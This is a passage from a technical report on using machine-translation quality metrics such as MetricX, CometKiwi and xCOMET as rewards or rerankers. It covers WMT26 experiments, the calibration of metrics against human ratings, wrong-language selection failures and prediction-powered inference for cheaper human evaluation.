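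Kim and colleagues also tested the effect of naturally occurring errors in references, by scoring the 288 error-free English–German translations against a second human translation. chrF averaged 59.9 when the second translation was also error-free and 52.2 when it had errors. xCOMET fell from 0.961 to 0.910, and CometKiwi from 0.963 to 0.895. CometKiwi doesn't use a reference, so errors in the reference can't explain its drop. Translators probably make more errors on difficult texts, and the metrics seem to give even good translations of such texts lower scores. The raters may also have missed errors in those translations.

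#### Post-edited and from-scratch translations

*FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) describes a language-model judge that the same three researchers entered in the task. It prompts GPT-4.1 mini separately for accuracy, fluency and consistency, then adds up the severities of all the errors found. By these scores, machine output that people had post-edited had an average rank of 1.3, the best of any entry. Translations that people had written from scratch averaged 13.3, in the middle of the table. Only Czech–German and Czech–Vietnamese had both kinds of translation, and in both pairs FACET ranked the post-edited version first and the from-scratch version 15th.

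The FACET paper suggests that post-editing may produce more polished text, or that the judge may penalise the freer wording of people who translate from scratch. *In the Blind* reports that human ratings released later placed the from-scratch translations first among 44 entries in its 16 language pairs, and post-edited translations second or eighth, depending on how one averages the scores. The language pairs overlap only partly with FACET's, but the ratings favour the second explanation. A model trained on a judge that penalises freer wording might learn to stay close to the structure of the source. The idiom counts from WMT25 showed no such effect in Serbian systems trained with other rewards, so this remains a risk to test for.

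#### Errors that people do not make

A metric that scored every human translation correctly could still be a dangerous reward. Human translators misread sentences, leave things out and write stiffly, but they do not translate a news story as a hotel review, write the whole translation twice or switch from Kazakh to Russian. Optimisation favours whichever of the translation model's possible outputs the metric scores highest, so it can lead to errors that human translations never contain.

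Suppose a metric overrates a kind of text that makes up one in 1,000 of a model's samples but never appears in the human translations. Rating human translations wouldn't reveal the problem, however many were rated, but 3,000 rated samples from the model would have a 95% chance of including at least one example. Neither damaged references nor challenge sets are a substitute for these samples.

Meta-evaluation can also lead us to reject a suitable metric. A metric may underrate free human translations and still be harmless as a reward for a model that never translates so freely. Human-written texts can expose a bias in a metric, but they are little help in predicting how that bias will affect a particular model.

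### In the Blind: choosing a metric in advance

*In the Blind* comes close to a direct test of certification by meta-evaluation, because its team chose a metric on one year's human ratings, optimised with it, and received human ratings of the result afterwards. WMT26 had no human references for ten language pairs, so the team built substitutes for those and six others:

1. Seven models translated 3,277 documents with up to five prompts each, which gave 26 combinations and 80,063 candidates.
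2. MetricX-24, CometKiwi-XL and xCOMET-XL scored the candidates without references.
3. The team compared the three metrics with WMT25 human ratings to decide which to optimise.
4. A program selected one candidate per document.
5. WMT26 raters later scored the selections as a competing system.

#### The calibration

The comparison with WMT25 used 25,824 rated translations in seven language pairs. The first column below covers only the translation that people rated best for each paragraph, because selection mostly requires distinguishing between good candidates.

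| Metric | Correlation among the best translations | System ranking (Kendall's tau) | Pairs ordered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetricX-24 | 0.495 | 0.29 | 58.3% |
| CometKiwi-XL | 0.071 | 0.17 | 56.6% |
| xCOMET-XL | 0.166 | 0.12 | 55.9% |

MetricX led on every measure, and the team made it the main criterion. The correlation of 0.495 is weaker support than it looks, because it was computed across translations of different paragraphs. Each paragraph had only one translation, so the correlation can't show whether a metric gives the better of two translations of the same paragraph a higher score.

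MetricX's agreement with human scores may mostly reflect differences between languages. The best Icelandic translations had an average human score of 83.4 and the best Czech–German ones 98.7, and MetricX also scored the Icelandic ones worse. Across the seven language pairs, the average MetricX score correlates at 0.82 with the average human score, while the correlations for CometKiwi and xCOMET are −0.35 and −0.44. A metric can achieve a high correlation across language pairs by giving worse scores to translations into harder languages.

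The last column is closer to what selection requires, and the three metrics hardly differ there. Under the normal model, ordering 58.3% of pairs correctly corresponds to a correlation of about 0.26. At that correlation, the guarantee by Laidlaw and colleagues would cover pools of only two candidates, but the program chose from up to 26. Noise in the human ratings lowers both figures, so the true correlation may be higher. The team warns that individual selections are unreliable.

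#### The wrong-language documents

The team's first selector combined MetricX and CometKiwi ranks. By the identifier's count, it put 154 documents in the wrong language, including nine Indonesian texts mistaken for Malay. The WMT25 calibration did not reveal this problem. Its seven language pairs did not include Kazakh, Belarusian or Armenian, where the failure was most common.

One attempted fix was a form of MBR decoding that used COMET to compare the three top-ranked candidates. It reduced the count from 154 to 87. When several candidates are in the same wrong language, they raise each other's scores.

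The final selector used the MetricX score z, standardised within each document's pool, and subtracted a penalty if the identifier reported the wrong language with confidence p:

$$F = z - 3p$$

In one example of translation into Kazakh, a Russian translation of some film dialogue had the best score on all three metrics. Its MetricX penalty was 1.65, compared with 2.58 for the best Kazakh candidate. After standardisation, the Russian text scored 0.82 and the Kazakh text 0.71, so the Russian text would have ranked first. The language identifier classified it as Russian with full confidence, which lowered its score to −2.18.

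With this rule, the identifier flagged no documents as being in the wrong language, and the average MetricX penalty was 4.005, better than the first selector's 4.068. People had rated WMT25 translations with MetricX averages between 4.0 and 8.3 as good or nearly perfect. On the evidence available then, the selections looked as good as the previous year's best translations.

#### The human ratings

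WMT26 raters scored only the output of this final selector. It averaged 75.8 ESA points over segments and ranked 13th of 44. Averaged over documents, it scored 67.4 and ranked 20th, because most of the documents were speech transcripts, on which it did worst. Its score depended heavily on which model's translation it had kept. The last column compares the selector's output with that of six of the strongest competing systems on the same segments.

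| Translation kept | Segments | Average human score | Gap to six strong systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| From GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4,912 | 81.4 | 2.1 behind to 0.9 ahead |
| From one of five open models | 2,541 | 65.2 | 14.4 to 17.3 behind |
| Speech only, GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro | 584 | 80.1 | 0.4 to 3.5 ahead |
| Speech only, open models | 931 | 52.5 | 23.5 to 25.5 behind |

The texts in the second row were no harder, since Gemini's entry in the competition scored 82.8 on the first group and 82.5 on the second. Sending every text to Gemini would have averaged about 82.7, nearly seven points more than using the metric that won the calibration to choose among 26 candidates.

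The team also grouped the documents by whether MetricX scored the best open-model candidate above the best one from GPT-5.5 or Gemini, regardless of which candidate the selector kept. MetricX scored the open-model candidate higher on 1,579 of the 2,292 documents. On those, the selections averaged 69.8 and Gemini's entry averaged 80.8. On the other 713, the averages were 83.1 and 84.3.

MetricX rated Google's TranslateGemma best of all seven models and Tencent's HY-MT fourth, but the selections from these two averaged only 54.1 and 52.8 in the human ratings, counted by document. MetricX didn't favour open models in general, since it gave Tower-Plus, Aya and EuroLLM much worse scores than GPT-5.5 and Gemini. Among the selected text-only documents, its correlation with the human scores was 0.07.

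The developers of some candidate models may have tuned them on MetricX or a related metric, a possibility that *In the Blind* raises in general terms. TranslateGemma fits this hypothesis, since Google used a version of MetricX as one of its training rewards. If so, selecting with MetricX would add to earlier optimisation, and the pool size of 26 would understate the total optimisation pressure.

Another plausible explanation is that raters used information MetricX does not receive. They judged speech against the original video, and WMT26 counted failure to follow the organisers' instructions for each text as an error. TranslateGemma and HY-MT ran with their own short prompts, while the other models received those instructions. Running the same model with and without MetricX tuning, under the same prompt, would help separate the two explanations.

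The experiment has no control group, because nobody rated candidates chosen at random or by the other metrics. MetricX may still have been the best choice of the three, and its selections may have been better than the average candidate. But its good agreement on last year's texts did not mean that it would make good selections on this year's.

The language check also improved quality, which the calibration could not have predicted. In Armenian and Kazakh, it made the selector choose GPT-5.5 and Gemini almost exclusively, and the selections ended only 1.2 and 3.1 points behind the strong systems.

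### What agreement with people can establish

The selected translations were good enough for their intended use as references. On 1,363 segments that also had a from-scratch human translation, the team ranked 30 systems by chrF against each kind of reference. Kendall's tau with the ranking from human ratings was 0.83 using the selected translations and 0.82 using the human translations. Errors in individual references can average out over hundreds of segments, but that does not help a user who receives Russian text instead of Kazakh. The selected references still distorted the ranking somewhat. GPT-5.5, which had supplied 23% of them, had the highest chrF score but was only eighth in the human ratings.

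Meta-evaluation can also rule metrics out with little effort. The very low correlations for Portuguese–Emakhuwa, for example, rule out metrics for that language pair. When *In the Blind* fitted the best combination of its three metrics to the WMT25 ratings, xCOMET received a weight of −0.07, which was reason enough not to optimise for it.

Such tests should use the output of the model the developer wants to improve. If a metric scores low on WMT data, the developer may reject it even though it would have helped a weaker model, as CometKiwi-22 helped the small Qwen models.

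It is reasonable to use agreement to decide which of the remaining metrics to test first. Based on the WMT25 evidence, that would mean testing a language-model judge before a small trained metric.

### Rating translations at rising pressure

Certifying a metric as a reward requires human ratings of output optimised for it. For reranking, a developer can sample 256 candidate translations per text and find the one scored highest by the metric among the first 4, 16, 64 and all 256. Raters then score these selected translations and the ordinary output side by side, without knowing which is which.

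Because the pools overlap, fewer translations need rating. The winner among 64 candidates has a one-in-four chance of being among the first 16, in which case it also won that smaller pool. Each text therefore has an average of 3.25 different winners instead of four. Rating these winners and the ordinary output for 900 texts requires about 3,800 ratings, or 57 hours at the speed measured for contrastive ESA.

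If the difference between two ratings has a standard deviation of 21 points, as in the earlier estimate, 900 texts give a margin of about 1.2 points for one pool size. Covering all four sizes at once with 95% confidence requires a margin of about 1.6 points. If the average rating stayed the same at every size, the developer could certify that the metric lowers it by at most 1.6 points with up to 256 candidates. If the rating dropped at the largest size, the developer could still certify the metric for the smaller ones.

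An average rating can hide rare but severe errors. If none of 900 rated translations is in the wrong language, the true rate of this error could still be as high as one in 300. Automatic checks for language, length and numbers can supplement the ratings because they can cover far more output, but they detect only the errors that someone has thought to check for.

Certifying a metric as a reward requires rating the model's output at several stages of training, because a result from one stage doesn't carry over to later ones. In the experiments by He and colleagues, for example, wrong-language output surged late in training. The metric also has to be certified again if the starting model, language or metric version changes.

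### Correcting a metric with a human sample

Human ratings become cheaper if the metric helps to fill in the rest. Gao, Sicilia and Shi adapted a statistical method for this, prediction-powered inference, to comparisons of translation systems. In *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026), people rate a random sample of the segments, and a metric scores all of them. For each segment, let d<sup>H</sup> be the difference between two systems in human score and d<sup>M</sup> the difference in metric score. With bars for averages, the estimated difference in quality is

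$$\hat\delta = \bar d^{H}_{\text{rated}} + \lambda\left(\bar d^{M}_{\text{unrated}} - \bar d^{M}_{\text{rated}}\right)$$

The term in brackets compares the metric's results on the two sets of segments. It averages zero over repeated random samples, however biased the metric is, so a fixed λ leaves the estimate unbiased. If the rated segments happen to be unusually favourable to one system, the metric's results can be used to detect and correct for this.

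Suppose a developer compares reranked with ordinary translations on 1,000 segments and has people rate 200 of them. Reranking raises the metric score by 6.0 points on the unrated segments and 6.5 on the rated ones, but it lowers the human ratings by 1.0. With λ = 1, the corrected estimate is −1.0 + (6.0 − 6.5) = −1.5, a loss despite the large gain in metric score.

With the best λ and many unrated segments, the method saves a share of human ratings equal to the squared correlation between d<sup>H</sup> and d<sup>M</sup>, so a correlation of 0.5 saves 25%. Gao and colleagues propose the average of this share over all pairs of systems as a new meta-evaluation measure, the Prediction-Powered Saving Ratio. A developer with a rating budget can interpret it easily, but it does not measure whether a metric is safe to use as a reward. A metric with a strong negative correlation between d<sup>M</sup>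 and d<sup>H</sup> would also score well, because squaring removes the sign.

They tested the method on six WMT datasets from 2022 to 2024, using 20 to 200 rated segments and 800 unrated ones. Nominal 95% intervals based only on the GEMBA judge's scores contained the true difference about 30% of the time. The prediction-powered intervals contained it close to 95% of the time and were narrower than intervals from human ratings alone. With few ratings, the standard significance test can report too many false differences, so they recommend a permutation test, which compares the result with those obtained by randomly flipping the signs of the differences.

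None of these comparisons is between a system and an optimised version of itself. Optimisation may weaken the correlation between metric differences and human differences, because more of the gain in metric score comes from the metric's errors. At a correlation of 0.3, the saving is only 9%, so the method would remain reliable but cost almost as much as rating everything by hand. Using one metric as the reward and another for the correction might keep the correlation higher. The rated segments must still be a random sample of the optimised system's output, so each new pool size or stage of training needs new human ratings.
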